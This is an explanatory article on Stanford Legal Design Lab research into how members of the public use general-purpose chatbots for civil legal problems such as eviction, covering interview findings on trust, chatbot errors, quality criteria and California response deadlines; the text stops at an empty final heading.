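# Margaret Hagan's research on how the public uses AI chatbots for legal problems

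## Why a Stanford lab studied chatbots and everyday legal problems

Margaret Hagan directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford Law School, whose staff and students try to make American courts and legal services easier for ordinary people to use. Since June 2023, the Lab has interviewed members of the public about whether they would use a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for a legal problem, and has watched them try it. The published interviews number in the dozens, and the chatbots used in them are now several generations old.

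The legal problems in question are civil ones, such as an eviction, a lawsuit over an unpaid debt, or a divorce. They involve no criminal charge, and many never reach a judge, but they can decide where a person lives or who raises a child. In the United States, a person charged with a crime who cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one at public expense. There is generally no such right in civil matters, so people who cannot pay mostly manage alone. Stanford University (2026) estimates that about 20 million civil cases are filed in state courts each year, and that at least one side has no lawyer in 75 percent of them. A person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer is called a self-represented litigant. Eviction and debt collection are the worst areas, because courts handle these cases in bulk and an overwhelmed tenant or debtor can lose a home or part of a wage without ever really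 taking part.

### What the 92 percent figure measures

Legal aid, free legal help for people who cannot pay for a lawyer, meets only some of this need. Its largest American funder is the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974. In *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs* (2026), a statement on its budget request, the Corporation reports that the local organizations it supports turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who seek their help. Eligibility is already narrow, since a family of four qualifies in 2026 only with an income of $41,250 or less.

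The Corporation also produced the best-known number in this field. Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. *The Justice Gap* (Slosar, 2022) describes the survey behind that number. In late 2021 NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, questioned more than 5,000 adults, 2,003 of them from households at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty level. A problem counted as substantial if the respondent said it had affected them "very much" or "severely," and the 92 percent is a share of those problems, not of people.

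Most of those problems never reached a legal aid office. Low-income respondents had looked for legal help with only 25 percent of their substantial problems. Of those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46 percent cited worries about cost as a reason. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since people with incomes of at least four times the poverty level still went without enough help for 78 percent of their substantial problems. A free tool that answers at once could matter a good deal to people who never ask a lawyer, and nobody with legal training would be there to catch its mistakes.

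The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than some accounts suggest. Hagan and Groff (2024), in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*, write that the figure rose to 92 percent from 86 percent five years earlier. Slosar warns against this comparison because the 2017 study counted problems with any impact, while much of the 2022 analysis keeps only the serious ones, and the designs differ in other ways. No newer edition exists to settle the question. In April 2026 the Corporation was still quoting 92 percent as the result of its most recent survey, whose fieldwork ended almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

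### Information, advice and the practice of law

People without a law license can generally give someone in this position legal information but not legal advice. Illinois Courts (2025) define legal information as neutral, factual material about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as guidance about someone's rights and obligations in light of their own circumstances. For example, telling a tenant that they can file a written answer is information, while telling them that they should file one and what to argue is advice. Every state also has rules against the unauthorized practice of law. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Rethinking Unauthorized Practice of Law in the Age of AI*, these generally bar non-lawyers from representing others, giving legal advice or passing themselves off as attorneys, but Alaska interprets the ban narrowly while Georgia and Texas interpret it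 broadly. According to *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a retrospective on 25 years of work with the distinction, court clerks who were unsure where information ended and advice began tended to withhold help from people who needed it. Chatbots make the distinction even harder to maintain, because users naturally describe their own situation and ask, "what should I do?" In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. The company alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practiced law without authorization when it answered a self-represented litigant's prompts, according to Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*.

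### From search results to chatbots

Hagan trained as a lawyer but works largely as a designer. Her Stanford Law School profile, *Margaret Hagan*, lists a doctorate in international politics, a Stanford law degree from 2013, and then a year as a fellow at the university's design institute, where she launched the first version of the Lab. The Lab studies access to justice, meaning whether people with legal problems can get the help they need to resolve them fairly. She described how it works in an interview with the legal news service Law360, *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People* (Poggio, 2024). Staff and students interview litigants, advocates and others in the system to find out where people get stuck, then try to fix the problem, for example with a clearer summons, a changed court rule, a text-message reminder or a website. Eviction had been a main concern for several years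 before the chatbot work, which probably explains why an eviction notice became the test problem.

The Stanford Legal Design Lab has been interested in what people find online for almost as long as it has existed. In 2015 it began a project called Better Legal Internet. The idea was that search engines could send people straight to local help if legal aid providers published their services and eligibility rules in a standard format. Hagan (2016), in *The User Experience of the Internet as a Legal Help Service*, gave laypeople a fictional legal issue and examined how they searched for help and which websites they trusted. The study resembles the Lab's later interviews about AI. Hagan acknowledged that her participants were comfortable online and had good English, and she named people with limited technical skills, little English or less than a high school education as the groups that most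 needed further study.

In 2019 the Lab worked with legal aid organizations in Hawaii and Florida to audit Google, using phrases a worried person might enter, such as "reasons landlord can evict." Neither court websites nor legal aid websites ranked high, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Simple Tools Can Boost Access to Online Legal Information*. Hagan and Al Haider (2023), in *Does Googling Justice Work?*, developed the audit into a formal protocol for checking whether results match both the legal issue and the place where the person lives. They found low-quality information, pages for the wrong jurisdiction and an absence of links to government or legal aid. Pages for the wrong jurisdiction are a serious problem in American law because a tenant's deadline to respond can differ from state to state.

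Hagan said in a talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the AI research grew out of this earlier work on websites and search, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *User interviews on AI & Access to Justice*. In a search audit, researchers choose the queries and grade the results, so no members of the public take part. Their absence matters more with chatbots, because a chatbot's answer depends on what the person types and whether they ask a second question, and its effect depends on what they then believe.

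### Why ask the public

Hagan also wanted to hear from users because others usually speak for them. In the summary of *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* (Hagan, 2024), she observes that attorneys, court officials, advocates and regulators make proposals about what the public interest requires of AI. She offers her interviews to balance experts' assertions about what people need and prefer. She had raised a similar concern in the 2016 article, warning that online services designed without laypeople would suit the courts, legal aid groups and vendors that provide them.

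She gave Poggio a more practical reason. Earlier legal technologies had attracted press coverage, but neither the public nor staff at legal aid offices and court help centers had adopted them. Before building anything, she wanted to know whether people wanted to use AI for legal problems at all.

The argument is good when applied to people's wants, habits and trust. It is weaker on the quality of chatbot answers, because a tenant who has never seen an eviction case is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has given the wrong deadline. Hagan's research program did not rely on the public to judge quality, and her later work brings in legal professionals to do so.

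She takes the same approach to regulation. She told Poggio that the rules on unauthorized practice predate this wave of AI, and that her most productive conversations were about how to measure and improve the quality of answers. She and Amy Groff, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, later pointed to regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes certain rules for a service and tracks the risks to consumers. Minnesota was then planning one for AI tools that help people who represent themselves in court, following Utah's example.

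### The studies in order

The Lab consulted professionals first. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes a one-hour online session that the Lab and the Self Represented Litigation Network held in spring 2023 with court staff, legal aid lawyers, technologists and academics. That June, Hagan published a report on the opportunities and risks that people in the justice system saw in the new tools. Interviews with the public began the same month. Each participant considered a fictional legal problem and could try a chatbot on it while an interviewer watched.

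In autumn 2023 a class called "AI for Legal Help," open to students from across the university, took over the interviews. The class had a client, the Legal Services Corporation, whose technology grant program wanted to understand how the public uses AI platforms for legal assistance. According to Stanford Law School's *AI For Legal Help (809E) 2023-24*, students had to complete training in research ethics, follow an approved protocol for research on human subjects, and run interviews online and at courts. In December they presented preliminary findings to a workshop of technology companies, state bars, legal aid groups and others, and revised their analysis in response.

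Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) published the students' report in January 2024 under the class's name. The report is based on 43 interviews, about half over Zoom and half in person at the Santa Clara County Family Courthouse. The evidence consists of ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, comments in the participants' own words, and the students' notes on what people did. The conclusions are the students' and should not be attributed to Hagan. The Lab has also released a spreadsheet of interview data, with identifying details removed, through its *User Research on AI for Access to Justice*, so outsiders can examine some of the underlying answers.

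Hagan is the sole author of the journal article, published in April 2024 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. It combines a literature review with structured interviews and design sessions, in which members of the public looked at simpler and more complex versions of an AI tool and said how they would want to use it. In *A complexity science approach to law and governance*, the issue's editors, Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024), described the results as "likely not generalizable to all circumstances" and valuable mainly for the further research they suggest. That seems fair for interview work on this scale.

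Hagan was again the sole author of her next paper, *Measuring What Matters* (December 2024), written for JURIX, an annual European conference on law and computing. She had already taken a draft list of quality criteria to the conference's 2023 workshop on AI and access to justice, and she co-led the 2024 workshop in Brno, announced in Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Jurix ’24 AI for Access to Justice Workshop* (2024). *Measuring What Matters* combines three studies. In them, 46 community members tried AI tools and gave their views, 21 legal professionals ranked the importance of possible quality criteria, and legal experts assessed real AI answers to legal questions. In the student report, the students themselves judged what the chatbots got wrong, without expert assessment. The 46 community members probably overlap with the people in the students' 43 interviews, since both groups come from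 one continuing interview program, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

By the time that paper appeared, the class had shifted from background research on users and experts to developing and piloting AI tools. The Stanford Legal Design Lab announced the change for autumn 2024, with each student team paired with a legal aid or court group. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes one team's work with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino on software to draft letters requesting reasonable accommodations in housing, a slow job for the society's staff. Members of the public had used the chatbot directly in the 2023 interviews, but this tool was meant to help an organization that already gives legal help. Hagan had told Poggio to expect many such behind-the-scenes experiments because people in the field were more hesitant about consumer tools whose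 answers no human reviews. The class has continued to build tools since then, and *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) covers its latest round of legal aid systems.

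## What people did when they tried a chatbot on an eviction notice

The students' report for the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) gives the fullest account of the interviews. It covers 43 sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, in which two or three students sat with one participant and worked through an online form. Each participant received a $40 gift card.

### How an interview worked

The students recruited people who had been a landlord or a tenant for the Zoom interviews through a service run by the survey company Qualtrics. They approached the other participants in the lobby of the family courthouse in Silicon Valley. Some of those people needed legal help themselves, and others were accompanying a friend or relative. Family courts mostly handle matters like divorce and custody, so eviction was probably not what brought most of them there, though many participants mentioned having been in a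 similar housing situation. Three interviews were in Spanish and one was in Mandarin.

The students began each session with background questions, such as how confident the person was of resolving a legal issue and whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. They also asked participants to think about a dispute with a landlord or lender, to put them in the right frame of mind. Most answers were ratings from 0 to 6. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's data page, one opening question was how much the person would trust what an AI told them about a legal problem.

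Participants imagined arriving home to find an eviction notice, and chose ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat to help them deal with it. Those on Zoom shared their screens, while those at the courthouse typed for themselves or, if that made them uncomfortable, told a student what to type. Anyone who did not want to open an account could use Bing Chat or a student's login. The students watched and took notes, including how many prompts each person entered.

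Afterwards, participants rated the experience, answered the trust question again, said what they would do next, and gave their views on possible improvements to the tools.

The students told everyone to enter only details from the fictional case. A few people at the courthouse started typing about their own situations anyway, and the students steered them back. This was a sensible protection, since ChatGPT logged conversations and used them as training data, but it limits what readers can conclude from the study about how much people disclose.

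### Beginners, intermediates and "experts"

The students sorted the 43 participants by their answer to the question about past use of AI. About 40 percent (roughly 17 people) answered 0 or 1 and were labeled beginners. About 37 percent (roughly 16) answered 2, 3 or 4 and were labeled intermediates, and about 24 percent (roughly 10) answered 5 or 6 and were labeled "experts." "Frequent users" is a more accurate label for the last group, because the question measured how often people said they used AI, not how well they used it, and was not about law.

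The groups differed in how they understood the technology. Asked to describe AI to a friend, one beginner said, "I couldn't explain it." Many intermediates compared it to a Google search. One frequent user called it "a very advanced but imperfect predictive text mechanism" and added that it tries hard to please.

However, frequent users of AI were more likely to come from the Zoom sample, to be white and to be men, while beginners were more racially diverse and more likely to be women and to come from the courthouse. So when the two groups behave differently, the cause could be their experience with AI, but it could also be the setting, or that people who sign up for online surveys are already comfortable with computers.

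### Short conversations and broad questions

People had short conversations with the chatbots, entering an average of 1.6 prompts. If everyone entered one or more, at least about four in ten participants stopped after the first. Beginners entered slightly more, about 1.8 on average, but that may only be because their first answers were less useful or because a student sitting next to them encouraged another try.

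The students also observed that more experienced users wrote more specific prompts. A beginner typed "renters rights." An intermediate user asked, "What are my rights in the state of Florida for eviction?" A frequent user asked the chatbot to "please list websites that might be helpful."

These examples don't support the pattern very well. The frequent user's request is specific about the kind of answer wanted but includes nothing about the eviction, though it may have followed an earlier prompt that did. The Florida question is legally the best of the three, since eviction rules depend on the state. The students don't describe a method for scoring how specific a prompt was, so the pattern is based on their impression of a few dozen short texts.

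Most participants volunteered no details and asked generic questions. Some were concerned about privacy. One explained, "I don't want to put more personal information to get the answer I want." This participant was right that getting a useful answer from a chatbot requires giving personal information to a company.

It is hard to tell how common that worry was, because the study's design discouraged detail. Participants had just heard that they should share nothing private, and the scenario, as the students describe it, gave them little to share. A real tenant would have a notice with a date and the landlord's reasons, and would know how much rent they owed. Some people at the courthouse began typing about their own cases, which suggests that at least some users disclose a good deal when nobody stops them. Research on real conversations, such as JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About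 Unmet Legal Needs*, is better suited to answering this question.

### Helpful, but only somewhat trusted

Participants mostly liked the chatbots. On a scale where 6 meant "extremely helpful," frequent users rated the experience 4.7 on average, beginners 4.3 and intermediates 3.7. Weighted by group size, the overall average was about 4.2. People at every level of experience also said they preferred the chatbots to Google because the information was more relevant and more condensed.

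The students link the frequent users' higher score to their more specific prompts, but beginners wrote the broadest prompts of all and were still happier than intermediates. There were also only about ten frequent users, so their lead over beginners would disappear if two of them had each given a rating two points lower. It is safer to conclude only that most people found the chatbot fairly helpful.

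Participants' average trust rose from 2.3 before the task to 3.4 afterwards, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 6 (complete trust). The midpoint is 3, so the group moved from mild distrust to slightly more trust than distrust. One frequent user gave a high rating because the chatbot had produced facts and websites that the person already knew. A beginner's trust stayed low because they "cannot confirm that the information is accurate and credible." Both judged the answer by whether they could check it, which the frequent user could do from prior knowledge.

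The study can't establish that trying a chatbot makes people trust it with legal problems, because it had no comparison group. Such a group could have spent the same ten minutes reading a court's self-help page or using a chatbot with deliberate mistakes in its answers. For beginners who could not say what AI was, the first rating must have been close to a guess, and some change was likely once they had seen the chatbot work. Politeness may also have affected the second rating, since the students who had set up the demonstration asked the same question again within the hour.

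The rise in trust is plausible, since other research suggests that trust can grow with familiarity whether or not the answers deserve it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT frequently trusted it more, though people who already trust a tool will also use it more, so the influence may run in both directions. Students who reported understanding how such models work trusted it less. The strongest correlate of overall trust was confidence in ChatGPT's ability to provide references, a task at which it was known to be inaccurate.

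In the eviction interviews, no one compared each participant's change in trust with the quality of the answer they received. The average of 3.4 gives equal weight to a participant who had good reason to raise their rating, because they saw a correct and complete answer, and one who had no such reason, because they saw an invented organization. The average therefore can't show whether people's trust was misplaced.

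The students sometimes overstate their results. In arguing for better design, they write that people "already employ AI tools with a high level of trust," but a trust rating of 3.4 out of 6 is not high. A little later they refer instead to an "existing deficit in user trust." Their conclusion also describes a majority of participants as unfamiliar with the tool, although only about 40 percent were beginners. That is true only if intermediates, who had used AI before, also count as unfamiliar.

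### What people said and what they did

The students observed that a handful of participants who said they did not trust the chatbot still made approving comments as they read its answers. These participants also seemed to take particular facts for granted, such as the number of days required by an ordinance. A tenant can lose the case by getting that number wrong.

The students studied only a handful of people, and they interpreted remarks rather than measuring decisions. But a controlled experiment in a different field found a similar gap. *PaperTrail* (2026) compared a standard AI tool for questions about research papers with a version that linked claims in the answers to evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI when they used the version with evidence, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The sample is too small to rule out a modest change in reliance,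 and answering scholarly questions is different from facing eviction. Still, both results are evidence against using trust ratings to measure how carefully people treat an answer.

The students warn of overreliance, in which people act on a chatbot's answer without checking it as much as they should. They report that many interviewees showed "a degree of blind trust," with comments such as "sounded legit" and "it's hard for AI to do wrong." Some assumed that AI was especially dependable on legal matters. Bard had a button that ran a web search so that users could compare the results with its answer, but nobody pressed it during the interviews. The report does not give the number of people who chose Bard, so many people may have ignored the button, or only three or four may have missed it.

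Nobody in the study could overrely on a chatbot, because nobody had a case to lose. The closest participants came to making a decision was answering a question about next steps. They could choose as many as they liked from four options: calling or writing to someone, going to a search engine, talking to the landlord, or continuing with the chatbot. Calling or writing to someone was the most common choice in all three groups. Continuing with the chatbot was the least common among beginners and frequent users.

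A participant who called a legal aid office would probably hear about the deadline that the chatbot left out. But the "someone" participants said they would call could also be a friend or relative who knew no more than they did. Some might never have called anyone, since the answers record only what people said they would do, and low-income Americans seldom look for legal help.

The students point out that people may have had little interest in continuing the chat because they found the chatbot unhelpful, or because they felt they already had everything they needed. The second possibility is more worrying, and the satisfaction scores fit it better. Intermediates were the least satisfied group, and continuing the chat was the least popular choice in every group but theirs. The students conclude that very few users would continue with the platform. A few months later, Hagan described the Lab's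 interviews to Poggio and emphasized that many people were excited about AI for legal problems and would likely want to use it. Both accounts can be right, since a person can be finished with a chatbot for now and still plan to use it for their next legal problem.

### Errors that participants did not catch

The students saw the chatbots make two main kinds of mistake. First, some answers were inaccurate, and these sometimes included hallucinations, such as legal organizations, resources or court cases that did not exist. Second, the chatbots occasionally assumed a user's race, gender or other characteristics, and then gave information that was wrong for that person or even offensive.

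In other answers, a chatbot listed some of a tenant's rights, steps to take, deadlines or sources of help, but left out others with no indication that the list was incomplete.

The report gives no counts of these errors. The students write that inaccuracies happened "sometimes" and incomplete answers "often," which suggests that omissions were more common. No expert checked the answers, so the students may well have missed some mistakes.

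Participants seem to have noticed much less. The report quotes people who doubted the chatbot in general, like the beginner who could not confirm what it had written, but no one who identified a particular false statement or a missing step. The students wrote that a user given an incomplete list might conclude, "Nothing was missing, that was everything I needed."

In *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants* (Poggio, 2024), Stuart Levi, who co-chairs New York State's advisory committee on AI and the courts, imagines asking a chatbot for a legal brief that "looks all good to me." He goes on, "if I'm not a lawyer, what do I know?" The cases the brief cites could all be wrong.

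Levi is talking about invented cases, which a reader can check by searching for the case, or by calling the organization and finding that the number doesn't work. If the reader doesn't check, someone else may. According to the same article, in February 2024 the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed a self-represented litigant's appeal and fined him $10,000 because it found that his briefs contained citations AI had made up.

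If a chatbot's list of steps leaves one out, a tenant has to know that step already to notice it is missing, and a tenant who knew it would have had less need to ask. Reading the answer more carefully or checking each step won't help, because the listed steps may all be correct. The tenant may learn about the missing step only when a deadline has passed.

The short, broad prompts make this worse. If a tenant types only "renters rights," the chatbot doesn't have the state, the reason for the eviction or any dates. It can't work out the one deadline that matters, and can give only general information, such as the right to a habitable home and advice to speak to the landlord. But the answer is fluent, well organized and relevant to what the tenant typed, so the tenant has no reason to suspect that the question was the problem and doesn't send another. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), a study of queries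 people sent to a legal nonprofit's AI tool, similarly warns that skimming such answers may give users "a false sense of competence."

The students observed generic questions, incomplete answers and satisfied users, but they did not trace these person by person, so it is unclear how often the whole sequence happened in the interviews. A chatbot could interrupt the sequence by asking which state the tenant lives in before it answers. The students' proposals include suggested follow-up questions, because they saw the low average of 1.6 prompts as a fault in the tools as well as the users.

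### Whether later interviews changed the results

The Stanford Legal Design Lab says on its AI & Access to Justice Initiative page that it plans more interviews as the platforms and people's perceptions of them change. The students had also suggested going back to participants months later to see whether their trust and reliance had changed. But the results the Lab posted with its data dashboard date from early 2024, and the text of its data page gives no later interview count and mentions no follow-up with the same people. Hagan's later paper *Measuring What Matters* draws on 46 community members, only three more than the students' 43.

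The Lab had turned to building tools. *Putting AI to the Test for Legal Services*, a Legal Services Corporation announcement of a podcast with Hagan, describes the interviews and simulated scenarios as part of a first phase her team had just finished.

Outsiders could use the Lab's public spreadsheet from the original interviews to check how many people's trust fell during the session, which an average doesn't show, or whether trust rose as much at the courthouse as it did on Zoom.

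The sample is out of date, however, and reanalysis can't fix that. Most participants lived in Santa Clara County, where the students thought the nearby technology companies might have made people unusually familiar with AI. Even so, about 40 percent of participants had little or no experience with it. Three years later, Stanford researchers examined civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. More than a third showed signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

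## What people want from a legal chatbot and which mistakes hurt them

After the eviction exercise, the students described possible changes to the chatbots and asked participants how useful each would be, from 0 (not helpful at all) to 6 (extremely helpful). Their report for the Stanford Legal Design Lab gives these averages:

| Possible feature | Average rating out of 6 |
|---|---|
| A list of websites to visit for more information | 5.3 |
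| A location picker | 4.8 |
| An official checkmark on information that experts have approved | 4.3 |
| Warning labels | 3.9 |
| A government logo beside information from official websites | 3.4 |

These are stated preferences, not observed behavior. Every feature scored above the midpoint of 3, which isn't surprising when participants didn't have to give anything up to get them, so the order probably matters more than the levels. The students write that participants saw little value in warnings, but warnings still scored higher than the government logo. The high score for a location picker is encouraging because most people had typed generic questions, and it suggests that many would give their state or county if the chatbot asked.

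### Links as a check or as a next step

The students present the list of websites as a way to check a chatbot's answer, but nobody in the interviews pressed Bard's web-search button. The students blame the button's design, and they may be right.

Participants' comments suggest another explanation, that they wanted links to find out where to go next. One asked for "other websites, links, or directions," and another wanted phone numbers to call. Someone looking for a legal aid office's application page has no reason to press a checking button. If most people wanted links for this reason, the 5.3 is evidence of demand for referrals, and developers shouldn't count on people using links to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

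The students also report a widespread wish for clear next steps, but the comment they quote in support is a complaint from the beginner who could not confirm that the information was accurate. Hagan did describe the same wish, telling Poggio that people were looking for a plan of action, with steps to take, services that could help, and forms.

Others wanted reassurance. One frequent user mainly wanted confirmation, and would take a second opinion "even if it's from a soon-to-be-evil robot." But a fluent answer can reassure a tenant whether or not it is right. Another participant liked the question-and-answer site Quora, where people with the same problem described what had happened to them and how they felt. Such stories may be comforting, but they may describe evictions under another state's rules.

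Language and reading were further obstacles. A Chinese-speaking participant said their husband often doubted translated information. Other people asked for larger text, videos or answers read aloud. Bing Chat could respond in languages other than English during the interviews, but the students did not test whether those answers were legally correct.

The design sessions in Hagan's 2024 journal article covered whole interfaces rather than single features. The article's abstract presents the findings as directions for design, which suits the exploratory method. It does not report whether participants preferred the simpler or the more complex version of the tool.

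### What makes an answer good, and who decided

A tenant can like an answer that later leads to them losing their home, so for *Measuring What Matters* Hagan also asked legal experts to rank quality criteria and assess real AI answers. The research started from 22 possible criteria, listed in Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, which range from plain language and empathy to correct deadlines.

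Hagan arrives at four main criteria for judging a chatbot's answers. Accuracy means that the legal information is correct and that the answer gives enough context when a right is risky to use. Actionability means that the answer gives people concrete steps to take. Empowerment means that it helps them feel able to handle the problem, and strategic caution means that it avoids frightening them out of acting.

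Averaging the four scores would be a mistake, because a confident answer with the wrong deadline could score well on the last three. Hagan and Al Haider report that one of the Lab's student teams later had this problem with its own scoring system, so it took the worst failures, such as turning away an eligible caller, out of the average and made them pass-or-fail tests.

In her summary of the paper, Hagan says both users and experts gave citations to statutes and cases a low priority. She adds that most users don't read citations, although some could use them to check an answer or to show a landlord that they know their rights. This is compatible with the 5.3 for websites, since a link to a local legal aid office is different from a citation to a statute. The users also wanted a "legal GPS" that would identify their problem, direct them step by step and link to local forms and services.

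In Hagan's study, procedural errors were judged the most harmful, such as giving someone the wrong deadline, court or form. Partly true answers were rated more dangerous than completely wrong ones, because people are more likely to believe them. Hagan attributes these findings to the study as a whole, but they almost certainly come from the experts, since laypeople would struggle to recognize a wrong deadline. The findings are informed judgments about what would probably happen, because the researchers did not follow tenants through real cases.

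Even a correct answer can be dangerous. In many states, tenants may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make necessary repairs. But some tenants miss a strict procedural step or wrongly believe they qualify, and many landlords respond by starting an eviction. Hagan wants any answer about this right to mention the risk of eviction and refer the tenant to a tenants' organization. She would treat questions about recording the police, complaining about an employer and disputing a debt similarly.

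### Testing "often 7 days" in California

Hagan also argues that a slightly less precise answer with clear next steps is more useful than an accurate one with none. She compares two answers to a tenant. One says only that the landlord is violating state tenant laws. The other advises filing a response within a short time, "often 7 days," notes that the deadline may differ, and links to county forms and a local legal aid service.

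The second answer is clearly more useful, but it also carries a risk that the first doesn't. It gives a deadline, and wrong deadlines are among the errors that Hagan's study found most harmful. Hagan doesn't name a state, so she isn't making a claim about California. But most of the students' participants lived there, and its rules make a good test.

Suppose a landlord in California files an eviction case, and someone hands the tenant the summons and complaint on a Monday. According to California Courts' *What do these papers mean?*, the tenant has 10 court days to file a response. The count starts the next day and skips weekends and court holidays, so if there are no holidays, the deadline is the Monday two weeks later. A tenant who believed "7 days" would file a week early and be safe. If the server instead left the papers with someone else or posted them at the home, and then mailed a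 copy, the tenant would have more than three weeks from the mailing.

A chatbot can still harm tenants by giving a deadline that is earlier than the real one. A tenant who reads the answer on the eighth day might assume the case is lost and never file, and another might rush the form when there was still a week to find a lawyer. LAist reports that researchers have estimated that about 40 percent of California tenants in eviction cases lose because they don't respond in time.

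When Hagan's paper appeared in December 2024, California tenants still had five court days to respond to an eviction lawsuit. San Francisco Rent Board's *Unlawful Detainers will require a 10 day response starting January 1, 2025* announced the change to ten. Under the old rule, a tenant served on a weekday had seven calendar days if there was no holiday, so "7 days" would have been right. A tenant served on a Saturday had only six. A tenant who knew that weekends don't count, and so counted seven court days, would have filed too late.

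According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, many tenants missed the five-day deadline and faced eviction without a hearing. Staff at the Judicial Council of California (2024) recommended revising a court form so that it would not misstate the law once the new deadline took effect. Nobody can correct every old web page, and a chatbot trained on them may still give the deadline as five days.

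The greatest danger is that the tenant has a different document. In the Lab's scenario, the tenant comes home to an eviction notice. In California, a landlord gives that notice before filing a case, and it isn't a court form, according to California Courts' *Eviction forms*, so the tenant has nothing to file with the court yet. If the notice demands unpaid rent, the tenant can stay by paying in full within 3 court days, according to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *3-Day Notice to Pay or Quit* (2026). If the notice is served on a Monday, the deadline is normally Thursday. A tenant who thought they had seven days might not have the money ready until the next Monday, and the landlord could already have sued by then.

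In this situation, Hagan's model answer would itself be partly true and dangerous. It gives clear steps and a plausible number, but the number applies to a later stage of the process. The caveat and the legal aid link might save the tenant if the tenant contacts legal aid before Thursday.

Her claim therefore needs an exception for deadlines. An answer can simplify legal doctrine without much risk, but giving a typical number of days is safe only if the number applies to the right document and is no longer than the tenant's actual deadline. To avoid the problem, a chatbot would have to ask which state the tenant lives in, what the document is called, and when and how it arrived. Asking for missing information is already one of the Lab's 22 criteria. If the tenant can't answer, "call legal aid today" is safer advice than a typical number.

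In a post for the Stanford Legal Design Lab, Hagan draws on research on medical safety to distinguish an error from the harm it causes. In her example, a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant they have 60 days to pay overdue rent before the landlord can sue. The tenant sends a screenshot to the landlord, who gives in, so the error does no harm. In California, "7 days" is wrong for both the summons and the notice, but the error about the notice would usually hurt the tenant much more. An audit that only counted wrong answers would not measure that difference.

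### Better warnings or fewer

The students concluded that many people did not know how to use the chatbots safely and called for better warnings. When the students began work in September 2023, the chatbots generally advised users to consult a lawyer or legal aid organization. By December, ChatGPT also had a notice below the chat box saying it could make mistakes. The students pointed out that people often ignore such labels.

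They suggested making warnings more visible and labeling information that might be false. Labeling is difficult because software that could reliably identify its own hallucinations could leave them out. A more practical proposal was for the chatbot to respond to words such as "served" or "court date" by suggesting a follow-up question about what happens if the user misses the date, and by directing the user to a lawyer or another source of help.

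Hagan later cautioned that too many warnings can stop people from acting. A tenant who can't get a lawyer and has a court deadline in two weeks gains little from being told to consult one before doing anything. Her concern makes sense, but interviews and expert ratings can't show how many tenants a disclaimer would discourage. An experiment could measure this by giving people the same answer with and without the disclaimer and recording what they did next.

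Many professionals are more cautious. The Stanford Legal Design Lab acknowledges that lawyers and regulators routinely call disclaimers essential, and its 22 criteria include one disclaimer about speaking to a lawyer and another about possible mistakes. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the legal experts studied preferred chatbots that provide information and help users refine their questions over ones that give definitive legal judgments.

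Hagan and the students disagree less than they seem to, because a specific warning at the point of danger would satisfy both. Her advice on withholding rent includes a very strong warning, and the students wanted warnings that lead to a next step. A specific warning would be harder to build than a standard disclaimer because the chatbot would have to recognize the danger.

### Judging a tool by what happens to people

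Hagan advises developers to make answers usable as well as legally accurate. Legal aid groups that adopt chatbots should insist on plain language, local rules, and referrals to real offices and forms. The students also proposed public workshops on how algorithms work, how to write prompts, and how to verify answers. These might help in the long run, but they are too slow for someone who already has an eviction notice.

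She recommends that regulators adopt regular accuracy audits and rules against tools that deter people from seeking legal aid. Companies would have to disclose how their tools generate answers and whether legal experts have reviewed them. She told Poggio that researchers should rank the most popular platforms against clear benchmarks, in the hope that companies would improve them.

Hagan doubts that the rules on unauthorized practice of law are a good way to judge legal chatbots, because compliance doesn't necessarily match what consumers need or how their cases turn out. For example, a chatbot that gives a tenant only general information may comply even if the tenant then misses a deadline, while a tailored answer that saves the tenant's home might break the rules. Her draft method for the Stanford Legal Design Lab records the type of service, the mistake and any resulting harm. Regulators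 could use it to compare a chatbot with a human lawyer or with no help.

Regulators have a serious concern about this approach because evidence about outcomes arrives only after some people have lost their cases. Licensing rules apply before anyone gets hurt, and a state can discipline a lawyer who gives bad advice. Consumers share this concern, judging by research from the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Legal Futures reports that around three-quarters of people expected AI to make legal services easier to use, more affordable and more accessible. They also insisted on minimum guarantees of accuracy, human oversight and accountability for harm.

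Bad outcomes can also be hard to trace to a tool's mistake. One of the Lab's student teams worked on a tool that screens criminal records for charges a person can have cleared. Hagan and Al Haider report that the team worried a client might learn of a screening error only months later, when a court rejects the petition, and be unable to connect it to the tool.

Audits address part of the concern, because an auditor can test a chatbot without risking anyone's home. They don't determine who should compensate a tenant after a mistake. A regulator could adopt Hagan's measures and still hold companies liable.

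### How the 2026 class tests its tools

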